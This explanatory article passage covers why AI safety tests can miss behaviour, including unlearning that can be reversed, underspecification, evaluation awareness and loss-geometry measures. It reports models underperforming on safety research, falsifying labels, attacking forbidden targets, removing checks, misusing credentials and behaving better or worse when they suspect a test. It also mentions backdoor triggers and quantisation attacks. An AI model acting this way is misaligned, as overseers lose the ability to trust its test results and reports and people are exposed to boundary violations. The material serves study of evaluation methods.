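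Marosi and Antal (2026) made a larger comparison in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, using models trained on records of chess games. For some models, they removed every reply to check from the training loss, so those moves still appeared in the input but the models were not trained to predict them. Other models learned to answer check and then lost the skill, either because training stopped rewarding it or because the researchers used unlearning to remove it. Starting from the same score, the models that had never had the skill needed 5 to 20 times more data to acquire it than the models that had learned and lost it.

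Some of the unlearned models recovered the skill without being trained on it again. When ordinary training resumed without training the models to predict replies to check, those unlearned by gradient ascent (training that increases the loss on the unwanted skill) recovered within 12 steps. They again gave legal escapes 81% to 91% of the probability shared between legal escapes and moves that leave the king in danger. In models that had never learned the skill, that share changed by less than three percentage points. Harmless fine-tuning could therefore restore the skill in a model that had unlearned it, while having little effect on the skill in a model that had never learned it.

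Other experiments give a more mixed picture:

- In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), suppressed secrets returned after one to three training steps on the secret itself, but stayed suppressed during training on background text that didn't contain it.
- In image generators, *UNO* (2025) reports opposite results on two datasets. After a little retraining on forgotten faces, every unlearned model produced more of them than a model that had never seen them. With handwritten digits, every unlearned model produced fewer.
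- In the web-text models of Marosi and Antal, a grammatical skill took between 0.8 and 2.7 times as much data to acquire for the first time as to regain. In that experiment, two of the removal methods hadn't brought the skill down to the level of a model that never learned it.

*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studied a small ReLU model and describes one simple way a network can keep information while hiding it. A ReLU neuron's bias sets the threshold at which it activates. If the threshold rises far enough, the neuron stops activating, although the weights that detect the feature are still there. Restoring a single bias to its earlier value partly exposed the feature again. The researchers needed a saved copy of the earlier model to do this, and they don't claim that unlearning works this way in language models.

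All this suggests keeping dangerous material out of a model from the beginning. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested that approach by filtering the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The filtered models resisted attempts to teach them the missing material with 300 million tokens of text. Marosi and Antal point out that this was only 0.055% of the text the models had trained on. In their own experiment, a 7-billion-weight model trained on very little text about the programming language Rust lagged behind an unfiltered model. When the Rust text was restored, the filtered model closed half the gap with about 2% of the data that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy from scratch. They also found that a missing skill becomes easier to add as the rest of the model improves, so the lack of that skill offers less protection in a more capable model.

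Filtering isn't always the most durable option either. *DETER* (2026) reports that actively suppressing medical knowledge throughout initial training made it harder to add later than filtering alone or unlearning it afterwards did. Some kinds of suppression therefore resist relearning better than ignorance does. A model's failure to answer quiz questions is a poor guide to which kind of suppression or ignorance it has.

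### Defining likeness by what happens next

If two models with the same outputs can respond differently to training, one could compare them by their responses. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) defines two saved models as being in the same training state if they respond alike when someone disturbs their training and lets it continue. The definition is specific to a disturbance and a length of time, so two models might respond alike to one disturbance and differently to another, or respond alike for 500 steps and then diverge.

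Such a definition is useful only if a model's response is repeatable. Truong trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 97 and selected 114 checkpoints from 20 training runs. He continued training from each checkpoint in two ways that were identical except that in one he tripled weight decay, the pressure that shrinks the weights, for 200 steps. He then compared the two losses on held-out questions and repeated the procedure three times with different random batches.

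After 500 steps, lasting differences between checkpoints accounted for 93% of the variation he compared, and chance differences between batches accounted for the other 7%. The checkpoints' share fell to 59% after 1,000 steps and 53% after 2,000. A model's response to a nudge is therefore a measurable property of the model, at least in this toy task and over a short period.

Truong's checkpoints already had different outputs, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the variation comes from differences that don't show in the outputs. He also tried to predict which checkpoints from separate runs would respond alike to training, using fifteen measurements of their weights, activations and gradients. These seemed to improve the matching by 16%, but 30% of control trials with shuffled measurements did at least as well. For now, the dependable way to find out how a model responds to training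 is to train it.

### When rounding separates two models

Weights can also change without further training. To save memory, engineers often quantise a model, which means storing each weight with fewer digits. Given an input of 3, a ReLU neuron with an incoming weight of 1,000 and an outgoing weight of 0.001 contributes 3, as does one with both weights equal to 1. Rounding all the weights to two decimals turns the 0.001 into zero, so the first neuron now contributes nothing for any input, while the second does not change.

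In practice, quantisation usually fits the spacing of the allowed values to each group of weights, so a weight of 0.001 stays nonzero if the others in its group are equally small but is rounded to zero if they are much larger.

Rounding can also undo a safety measure. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, rounding to one decimal would make both values 0.5 and erase the change. Bakman and colleagues list several studies in which attackers prepared language models to become misaligned after quantisation, and another that found similar weaknesses in unlearning. Like the hair triggers, these attacks show what is possible, but not how often ordinary compression has such effects.

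### Testing the model that people will use

The simplest remedy is to repeat the safety tests whenever the weights change. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes current practice as training a model, freezing it, evaluating it and releasing it. An evaluation is then valid until the next update. If a model keeps learning from its users, the evaluation stops being valid, because the version they use six months later is not the one that passed. The post proposes limits on how far a deployed model may drift from its tested state, automatic re-evaluation when it exceeds them, and logs of what it has learned. It also notes that the leading models did not yet learn this way at scale.

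Models should be retested after compression, just as they should be after training. If customers will use the quantised version, testers should test that version, because passing at full precision doesn't guarantee that it will behave the same way once quantised. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the responsibility for retesting falls partly on whoever modifies them, since the developer may never hear about the changes.

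Retesting finds a problem only after an update has caused it. Testers could also check before release whether a model's safe behaviour is fragile. They could fine-tune a copy on harmless data, rerun the safety tests and compare the results with those of a trusted model after the same fine-tuning. If the model was made to forget some material, they could try to teach it that material again and see whether it learns faster than a model that never knew it. Both tests require access to the weights or a fine-tuning service, so testers with only a chat window can't run them.

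The result of a fine-tuning test depends heavily on the data used. A tester who fine-tuned the fragile Llama model on mathematics problems would have seen its rate of safe replies fall from 95.4% to 92.3%, and might well have approved it. Fine-tuning on general instructions would have revealed the fragility immediately. It makes sense to try more than one step size and several kinds of data, starting with whatever customers are most likely to use. Even a model that passes all of these tests could still fail one that wasn't tried.

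## If two models agree only on the tests, how differently can they behave elsewhere?

Suppose a simple program computes a score for each request,

$$f(x_1, x_2) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2,$$

and declines the request if the score is above zero. The input $x_1$ is positive for harmful requests and negative for harmless ones, while $x_2$ is 1 for requests in Welsh and 0 for all others. If every test is in English, $x_2$ is always 0, so $w_2$ has no effect on any test result. Here are three versions of the program, all with $w_1 = 1$.

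| Request | $w_2 = 0$ | $w_2 = -5$ | $w_2 = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, in English ($x_1 = 3$) | 3, declines | 3, declines | 3, declines |
| Harmless, in English ($x_1 = -2$) | −2, helps | −2, helps | −2, helps |
| Harmful, in Welsh ($x_1 = 3$) | 3, declines | −2, helps | 8, declines |
| Harmless, in Welsh ($x_1 = -2$) | −2, helps | −7, helps | 3, declines |

The three versions are test-equivalent, with identical scores. But one complies with any harmful request in Welsh, and another refuses every Welsh request in the table.

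Training won't fix this if the training data are all in English too. The gradient for $w_2$ is the error multiplied by $x_2$, which is zero, so $w_2$ stays at whatever random value it started with. Weight decay would shrink $w_2$ towards zero, which happens to be what the developers want here, but nothing in the training data shows that zero is the right value.

Changing $w_2$ leaves the test results the same only because of which inputs the testers chose, much as the tanh network gained free directions when its only input was 1. Over all inputs, different weights always give different functions, so the program has no symmetries and no singularities. Two models could therefore agree on every test and still behave differently in use even if neural networks had no singularities. A table that stores one answer per question has the same weakness, since changing the answer to an untested question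 doesn't affect any test.

### Underspecification

The usual name for this problem, underspecification, comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). They call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data, meaning examples from the same source as the training data but kept back for testing. They compare it to a set of equations with too many unknowns. The English tests of the scoring program give equations such as $3w_1 = 3$, none of which contains $w_2$.

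A model can also fail in new settings because its training data contained a misleading pattern. D'Amour and colleagues mention a program for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks did predict cancer in the data, so the most accurate model would use them, and every copy trained on those data should learn to do the same. Under underspecification, models that work differently can fit the data equally well, so copies trained in the same way should fail in different ways. To tell these two problems apart, D'Amour and colleagues trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, and gave them specially designed tests. The results varied between copies in every application they tried, including medical imaging and predictions from patients' health records.

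The best-known language example is *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019), which fine-tuned 100 copies of Google's language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies started from the same BERT weights and trained on the same examples, differing only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final layer.

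On the standard test, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. A diagnostic test then checked for shortcuts, such as assuming that one sentence follows from another if it uses the same words. (If the nurse called the plumber, it doesn't follow that the plumber called the nurse.) On examples where the subject and object were swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, while guessing would have given 50%. Across the whole category of examples that reuse words misleadingly, it ranged from 5% to 55%. The copies were reasonably consistent on the diagnostic test's five other main categories.

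The copies weren't quite test-equivalent. On average, two of them gave the same label on 93.1% of the 9,815 standard examples and disagreed on the other nearly 700. But a developer who looked only at the scores would have seen a spread of 1.2 percentage points and had no reason to expect a 66-point spread elsewhere.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) later reported that the copies that handled the misleading examples and the copies that were misled by them lie in separate basins of the loss landscape, with higher loss in between. So the two groups are separate solutions rather than points along one flat valley. Ordinary training reached both from nearly the same starting point.

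Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, who also build on underspecification, argue that models generalise differently because their internal algorithms and representations differ. In one sense this has to be true, since two networks with the same design and weights would agree on every input. The practical question is whether anyone can recognise the relevant difference before an unusual input exposes it.

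### Untested directions in recent language models

A frontier language model costs too much to train 100 times for an experiment, so recent studies mostly take finished models and change a part of the situation that standard tests hold fixed.

Models can behave differently depending on whether they are told that someone may be watching. Ray, Srivastava and colleagues gave ten language models everyday dilemmas, along with a rule that required them to set aside a value such as sympathy. The prompts indicated either that somebody might monitor the answers or that nobody would. As Fadelli reports in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, the gap between how often a model followed the rule in the two conditions ranged from about 5 to about 50 percentage points. If a tester always mentioned monitoring, a model with a 5-point gap and one with a 50-point gap could get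 the same score, yet follow the rule at very different rates when told that nobody was watching.

A model's behaviour can also depend on what the work is for. OpenAI researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model of September 2026, was abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist when it worked on safety research. They built pairs of matched coding tasks, one presented as safety research and the other as capabilities work. Astra met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria in the safety version and about 16% in the other, according to the OpenAI report that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol didn't show this gap. Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, said they had no evidence that the underperformance was strategic and suggested that the tasks may have looked dubious to the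 model. Whatever the cause, a test that used only one of the two framings could not have revealed the gap.

Moving from answering questions to taking actions is a bigger change. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, criticise tests that describe a situation in a paragraph and ask the model what it would do. In one of their examples, the model is told that its developer will replace it tomorrow and asked whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent (a language model connected to tools so that it can act) would encounter the same fact very differently, perhaps as one line in an email, surrounded by messages about lunch and a fire safety policy, with no list of options to choose from.

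Using the questionnaire to predict how the agent will behave assumes that behaviour carries over both from the bare model to the model with tools and from the tested situations to all others. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young focus on the first assumption, which they think is probably wrong, though they concede that their evidence is preliminary and the question is still open.

### What a clean test result establishes

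A passed test is still evidence, and it's easy to calculate how much. Suppose a model fails on a fraction $p$ of the prompts that people send, and a tester draws $n$ of those prompts independently and at random. The probability of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still give a clean result at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

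This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. With 10,000 prompts and no failures, it is 0.03%. The true rate may be much lower, even zero. But if 1.2 billion people a week use the model and each sends one prompt, a rate of 0.03% means 360,000 failures a week, and the test can't rule that out. To lower the bound to one failure a week, the tester would need to run 3.6 billion prompts without a failure. If some prompts fail, the bound is higher. With 12 failures in 1,000 prompts, as in the scam example, it is about 1.9%.

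The bound assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of real use. Suppose one real prompt in 1,000 is in Welsh and the model fails on all of them. It would then fail 1.2 million times a week, more than three times what the bound allows. The tests would miss these failures if all 10,000 prompts were in English, whereas a random sample of that size would include about ten in Welsh.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how a small change to the prompt can invalidate such a bound. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task that involved labelling data. In 20,000 control runs, the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate labels would do, and Astra never falsified one. The 3/n rule therefore gives an upper bound of 0.015% on the falsification rate. In 10,000 other runs of the same task without that explanation, Astra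 falsified labels 17 times, a rate of 0.17%, which is more than eleven times the bound. The bound was correct for prompts with the explanation, but it covers repeated runs of one task, which are much weaker evidence of general safety than runs of 20,000 different tasks would be.

The same card has a larger contrast. OpenAI gave Astra extremely hard hacking exercises and planted an easier way to get the answer, which was to attack a forbidden target. Astra never attacked it, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4% of cases. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own simulation of difficult hacking exercises, in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, Astra still attacked outside targets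 in 2 of 500 runs. OpenAI warns that a rate of zero in its test doesn't show that the model would respect every boundary elsewhere.

Attackers make the assumption of random use even less realistic, because they search for prompts that make the model fail. If 0.03% of an attacker's attempts succeed, 10,000 independent attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. The attacker can then reuse or publish the successful prompt, which raises the failure rate in real use even though the model hasn't changed.

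### When a model can tell a test from real use

If the tests include no Welsh, testers can add it. A cue that separates tests from real use is harder to deal with. Let $x_2$ be 0 whenever something in the input suggests a test and 1 otherwise. If testers never manage to remove the cue, $x_2$ is 0 in every test, so $w_2$ again has no effect on the results and can have any value.

A model with fixed weights responds only to its input, so any cue that it is being tested must appear there. Tests often contain such cues, for example an implausible reply from a simulated tool or an overly convenient opportunity to misbehave. A model's ability to recognise a test is called evaluation awareness.

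Modern models usually write out some reasoning before they answer, so researchers can count how often that reasoning mentions being in a test. Apollo Research and OpenAI's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) measured this rate in two OpenAI models before and after training against covert rule-breaking. The rate rose from 2.3% to 4.5% in o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% in o4-mini. Safety training isn't the only cause, because the rate also rose from 2.0% to 20.6% during an experimental training run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

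The rates in the 2026 system cards are often much higher. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports significantly more stated awareness of being evaluated than in earlier models. For the Claude Mythos 5.2 card, an investigator also uses interpretability tools to look for signs of awareness in the model's internal activity, and another model scores the findings from 1 to 10. The LessWrong user cheema collects the results in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). The table puts these next to the figures for OpenAI's models from the Astra card.

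| Model | Setting | Share with signs of awareness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's tests for deception, very high reasoning effort | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same tests and effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same tests, maximum effort | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated continuations of real coding tasks | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same simulated tasks | 9.6% |
| Various OpenAI models | The original coding tasks | 0.76% |
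| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's audits, internal signs | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | The same kind of audit | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | The same kind of audit | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | The same kind of audit | 43% |

The OpenAI rows are based on written reasoning and the Claude rows on internal signs, so the two groups can't be compared. Within each group, the newest model has the highest rate. GPT-6.2 Astra continued the trend, showing more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to the system card that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models also went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

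A model can also register that it is being tested without saying so in its output. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) fitted a simple linear classifier to the internal activations of six models, and in all six it separated test prompts from ordinary ones with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that such internal signals get stronger with size across 15 models, from 0.27 to 70 billion weights. These results may not show that the models recognise tests, because test prompts often have a particular format, such as a list of options, and a classifier might detect only the format. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats whether the signal reflects more than format and whether recognising a test changes safety behaviour as separate questions.

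### Does awareness make models look safer?

Models sometimes behave better when they recognise a test. In controlled comparisons, Apollo Research found that o3 broke rules covertly less often when it reasoned about being in a test. Test awareness might therefore explain part of the project's main result, a fall in covert actions from 13% to 0.4% after the new training. Only 4.5% of runs mentioned a test after training. If the percentages refer to the same runs, stated awareness can explain at most 4.5 points of the 12.6-point fall, and only if every one of those runs would otherwise have involved a covert action. Awareness that the model didn't state could explain more.

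Models can differ in how much they change their behaviour when told that they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two Anthropic models on a task that offered an improper shortcut, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. Claude Fable 5.1 took it in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. The experiment covered only one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

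Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six OpenAI models responded to warnings and restrictions in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models' reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

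Success seems to depend on what the model's reasoning identifies as the aim of the test. The models succeeded 61.3% of the time when their reasoning correctly identified the aim as respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it identified the aim as resisting malicious instructions planted in the material. This makes sense, because a model that treats the warning as a planted instruction has a reason to ignore it. Hsu and Arnesen checked this by changing the prompt. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them the right or wrong aim moved their scores substantially in opposite directions. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and the sample was small, with six models from one company.

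AISI's result for Astra may have a similar problem. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the hacking exercise might be simulated, and AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected its actions. If Astra only attacks targets that it has correctly identified as fake, the 60 attacks are much weaker evidence of how it would act towards real systems.

Developers disagree, or don't say, how much a model's awareness of being tested should lower confidence in a test. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported "only modest behavioral effects". cheema complains that the later card for Mythos 5.2 gives almost no estimate of the effect's size or even its direction. Apollo didn't consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way, because the model showed so much awareness and Apollo had so little time for testing.

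### What wider testing can recover

In the scoring program, a single Welsh request reveals $w_2$. If the score for $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$ is −2 and $w_1$ is 1, then $w_2$ must be −5. A linear program with 1,000 inputs would need 1,000 linearly independent tests, which would determine its behaviour completely. This works only because we know the program is linear. A language model that handles one Welsh request properly may still fail on another, or fail only when the request is in Welsh, comes late in a long conversation and involves a spreadsheet. With 30 such yes-or-no features, there are over a billion combinations.

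Testers can still do much better than a single average score. D'Amour and colleagues describe three ways to look for hidden differences: report results separately for each group of inputs, test on data that differ from the training data in a known way, or change one feature of an input and compare the outputs. OpenAI's matched safety and capabilities tasks use the third method. The comparison was simple, but the researchers thought of it only after they noticed odd behaviour in their own work that the company's automatic monitors had mostly failed to flag.

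To make the tests less recognisable as artificial, OpenAI also restarted 54,218 real coding tasks at a late point and let Astra continue them, while another program simulated the responses of its tools. A model that tried to pick out the real continuation chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. The difference remained when tasks where either model's reasoning mentioned a test were left out, which is some reassurance that Astra wasn't just better at spotting tests. However, this check can't rule out test awareness that didn't appear in the written reasoning.

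Adversarial testing searches for failures directly. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, accepts that nobody can test a model in every possible situation, and describes using agents to search for misbehaviour alongside fixed tests and monitoring of real use. Infobae reports that these searches found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records. One confirmed failure of this kind proves that the behaviour is possible, even if the model behaved well on thousands of random prompts.

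A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. The 3/n rule doesn't apply, because the searcher isn't drawing prompts at random from real use, and a more skilful searcher might have succeeded. The results also depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking models with hidden malicious instructions, estimated that these had an 8.5% chance of getting through to Astra at least once in 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This improvement was measured on a set of 1,810 known attacks. In the worst case, a model behaves normally until a particular cue appears, and no realistic amount of searching would find that cue. Researchers have deliberately built models with such hidden triggers to prove that they can exist.

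Ordinary tests can still rank models correctly even when they give the wrong failure rate. OpenAI found that models with better scores on the warnings test also tended to respect warnings more often in real use, even though the scores themselves were too low. Monitoring after release gets closer to the true rate because it uses real inputs, but it finds failures only after they happen. Past prompts are also an incomplete guide to future use, because people ask more of a more capable model, and older prompts won't include the requests that only the new model makes possible.

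## Can the geometry of the loss reveal a change that outputs do not show?

To measure the local learning coefficient (LLC), researchers keep the data fixed, change the model's weights slightly and record how much the loss rises, whereas behavioural tests change the inputs and keep the weights fixed. The LLC describes how quickly the volume of low-loss weights around a solution shrinks as the loss tolerance shrinks. It can differ between networks with identical outputs, as it did for the idle and shared tanh networks. Labenz, introducing the Cognitive Revolution interview, says the LLC can help identify "what might otherwise be invisible internal phase changes" during training.

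### How to estimate the coefficient

Nobody can calculate the volume of low-loss weights around a large trained network, so Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC by sampling. Their program starts at the trained weights $w^*$ and takes many small steps. Each step combines a move downhill on the loss, a pull back towards $w^*$ and some random noise:

$$\Delta w = \frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big(-n\beta\,\nabla L_m(w) + \gamma\,(w^* - w)\Big) + \text{noise of variance } \epsilon.$$

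Here $\nabla L_m$ is the gradient of the loss on a random batch of $m$ examples. The steps continue until the loss stops rising. The program then averages the loss over the later samples, subtracts the loss at the start and multiplies by $n\beta$:

$$\hat{\lambda} = n\beta\,\Big(\text{average of } L_n(w) - L_n(w^*)\Big), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\log n}.$$

With this choice of $\beta$, the multiplier is $n/\log n$.

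A loss with a single weight shows why this works. If $n$ is 10,000, then $n/\log n$ is about 1,086. If the pull is too weak to matter and the loss rises as the square of the weight's displacement, the sampled losses exceed the minimum by 0.00046 on average. Multiplying by 1,086 gives an estimate of 0.5. A steeper rise gives the same estimate, because the samples stay closer to the minimum. If the loss rises as the fourth power instead, the average excess is 0.00023 and the estimate is 0.25. If the loss doesn't rise at all, the estimate is zero. These estimates match the exact contributions of squares, fourth powers and free directions.

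The user has to choose several settings. The table compares the settings Lau and colleagues chose for ResNet18, an image classifier, with those Urdshals, Lau and colleagues chose in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) for a language model with 6.9 billion weights.

| Setting | ResNet18 | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Small photographs | General text |
| Multiplier $n\beta$ | $n/\log n$ | 30 |
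| Strength of the pull, $\gamma$ | 1 | 300 |
| Step size, $\epsilon$ | 0.0000002 | 0.000003 |
| Number of steps | 3,000, discarding the first 90% | 100 in each of four runs |
| Batch size | 2,048 images | 32 texts |

Lau and colleagues find that the step size matters most. If it is too small, the samples don't spread far enough and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors raise the estimate or make the calculation fail. If the pull toward the starting weights is too weak, the samples may reach weights with a lower loss, which can make the estimate negative. If the pull is too strong, it outweighs the effect of the loss. To find suitable settings, *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) looked for a range in which changing them didn't change the estimate.

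Researchers can check estimates of the learning coefficient on deep linear networks, which stack many layers without activation functions, because a formula gives the exact value for these networks. Lau and colleagues' estimates were close to the exact values for networks with up to 100 million weights. For most other large networks the exact value is unknown, so researchers rely on comparing estimates made with the same settings.

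### What the estimates have shown during training

Lau and colleagues trained copies of ResNet18 with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum (how much of each step carries over into the next). In most runs the training loss fell to zero, so it no longer differed between copies. The LLC still differed, and was lower for copies trained with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum. But these copies also classified new images more accurately, so an ordinary test would have shown a difference too.

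Hoogland and colleagues divided the training of their small language model into stages by smoothing the curve of LLC estimates and placing a boundary wherever it levelled off. This gave five stages, and the first four matched the word patterns and attention heads described earlier. Training runs with other random seeds produced similar stages.

The LLC curve showed them when to look for a change, but not what the change was. Some of their other measures used only outputs, such as a score for how well the model uses earlier text to predict what comes next, so they could also see the model learn that skill from its behaviour. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies the LLC to grokking, which is also visible in behaviour.

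Hoogland and colleagues got a more favourable result with a transformer of about 50,000 weights, trained to fit linear rules. The LLC showed clear stage boundaries that simpler, standard measures of curvature (how steeply the loss rises around the trained weights) did not show. But none of these experiments shows the LLC detecting a change while every behavioural measure stayed the same.

### Does the method work at 7 billion weights?

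In the interview's introduction, Labenz says that Timaeus has applied its techniques to models with 7 billion parameters and can identify when important circuits appear. The study by Urdshals and colleagues supports the claim about size, since they estimated the LLC for Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

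Their results don't support the claim about phase changes. In every model with more than 70 million weights, the LLC rose smoothly during training. They used saved versions from step 2,000 to step 90,000, so their curves can't show whether anything more abrupt happened earlier. They were studying compression and didn't look for circuits. In the same interview, Murfet is more cautious than Labenz and says nobody expects to see hundreds of clear step changes in large models.

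Urdshals and colleagues rounded each model's weights to fewer and fewer allowed values until the loss had risen by 0.5. Versions with higher estimated LLCs needed more allowed values, and the relationship was nearly linear over much of training. This suggests that the estimates measure something real, since rounding is a separate test of how much precision the weights need. But the evidence is weaker than it looks because the LLC and the required number of values both rose during training, and other quantities that grow during training might show a similar relationship.

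The exact values of the estimates are also uncertain. Urdshals and colleagues say that the theoretically correct $\beta$ is too small to give stable estimates in their experiments, and that the estimates vary with $\beta$. They also say that the mathematical guarantees for this kind of sampling require conditions that don't hold for all neural networks.

### A test against a known circuit

If the LLC can reveal a change of mechanism, it should agree with what researchers find by studying the model's components directly. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, tested this on Pythia-1B with a task that required closing nested brackets correctly. For example, after "( [ ]" the next closing bracket should be ")". They identified 26 of the model's 144 components (attention heads and neuron layers) as the circuit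 for this task by removing parts of the model and observing its predictions, without using the geometry of the loss.

At the end of training, removing components with higher estimated LLCs tended to do more damage. The rank correlation was 0.64, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It was only 0.16 on brackets in natural text, where the researchers hadn't identified a circuit.

The researchers also followed the model through 154 saved versions. When the total curvature around a component's weights changed, the effect of removing that component tended to change too, with a typical correlation of 0.51. However, the correlation was almost the same, 0.50, when they compared each component's curvature with the median effect of removal across all components. Most of the agreement therefore came from a trend shared by the whole model, so it gives little information about when a particular mechanism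 formed.

A different measure, which counts how many directions in the weights the data constrain, was more specific to each component. Its correlation with changes in the effect of removing a component was 0.47 for components outside the circuit but only 0.09 for those inside it. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component grew more important by becoming stronger along directions the data already constrained, which changes the total curvature but not the count.

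With standard settings, their LLC sampling moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When they pulled the samples toward the original weights strongly enough to prevent this, the samples reflected only that pull. A standard LLC estimate for a model of this size may therefore provide little information about the weights that preserve its behaviour.

Ji and colleagues dealt with this by using only samples that kept the predictions nearly unchanged. Within that region, the loss was almost exactly quadratic, and terms beyond curvature made up only 0.032% of the LLC estimate in a typical case. The estimate therefore added almost nothing to an ordinary measure of curvature there. This doesn't contradict the result for the 50,000-weight transformer, because that experiment used a different model and didn't restrict its samples in the same way. Neither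 study determines whether the extra information in standard estimates comes from equivalent weights or from weights that already behave differently.

### How the weights respond to different data

An LLC estimate uses one set of data, while a related measure, the susceptibility, describes how the sampled weights would respond if the data changed slightly. In the interview, Hoogland gives the example of giving computer code more influence relative to encyclopaedia text, then asking which parts of the model respond most.

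Suppose $L$ is the loss on the original data, $L'$ is the loss on the new data, and $h$ is the share of new data in the mixture. Let $\phi(w)$ be any quantity that depends on the weights, such as the size of one weight. If the samples come from the distribution described above, then the average of $\phi$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dh}\,\mathbb{E}[\phi]\Big|_{h=0} = -\,n\beta\;\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi(w),\, L'(w) - L(w)\big).$$

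Researchers can estimate the right-hand side from samples they have already drawn, without retraining the model. If weights that raise $\phi$ also tend to do better on the new data than on the old, $\phi$ rises as the share of new data grows.

The program that scored requests in English and Welsh is a simple example. It computed $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where $x_2$ was 1 for Welsh and 0 otherwise, and the version that complied with harmful Welsh requests had $w_2 = -5$. Suppose the correct score is $x_1$ in both languages, $x_1$ averages zero, and the loss is half the squared error. With the multiplier and pull from the Pythia study, the rate of change is 0.5 for $w_2$ and zero for $w_1$. If 1% of the data were Welsh, the average $w_2$ would move from −5 to about −4.995. The rate for $w_2$ is −0.5 in the version that refused Welsh requests too often, where $w_2 = 5$, and zero in the version with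 $w_2 = 0$.

The susceptibility therefore separates three programs that had identical results on every English test, and it shows which weight is responsible. But the calculation needs Welsh requests with correct answers, and a tester who has those can run the program on them directly. Susceptibilities may help explain a difference in behaviour, but testers still have to think of the right kind of data.

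*Structural Inference* (2025) used susceptibilities to identify internal structure in small language models, and *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) followed up on that work. *Patterning* (2026) describes susceptibilities as the tool that connects data to structure. Ji and colleagues report that researchers have since applied this family of methods to a 9-billion-weight reward model (a model that scores another model's answers). They add that, before their study, work at this scale had no independently identified mechanism to compare the results with.

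### Two equivalent networks with the same coefficient

The plain and rigged networks that add $x_1$ and $x_2$ are a good test for the LLC because they give identical outputs until a single training step makes the rigged one fail. The plain network's hidden neurons copy the two inputs, while those in the rigged network compute $x_1 - 50x_2$ and $51x_2$.

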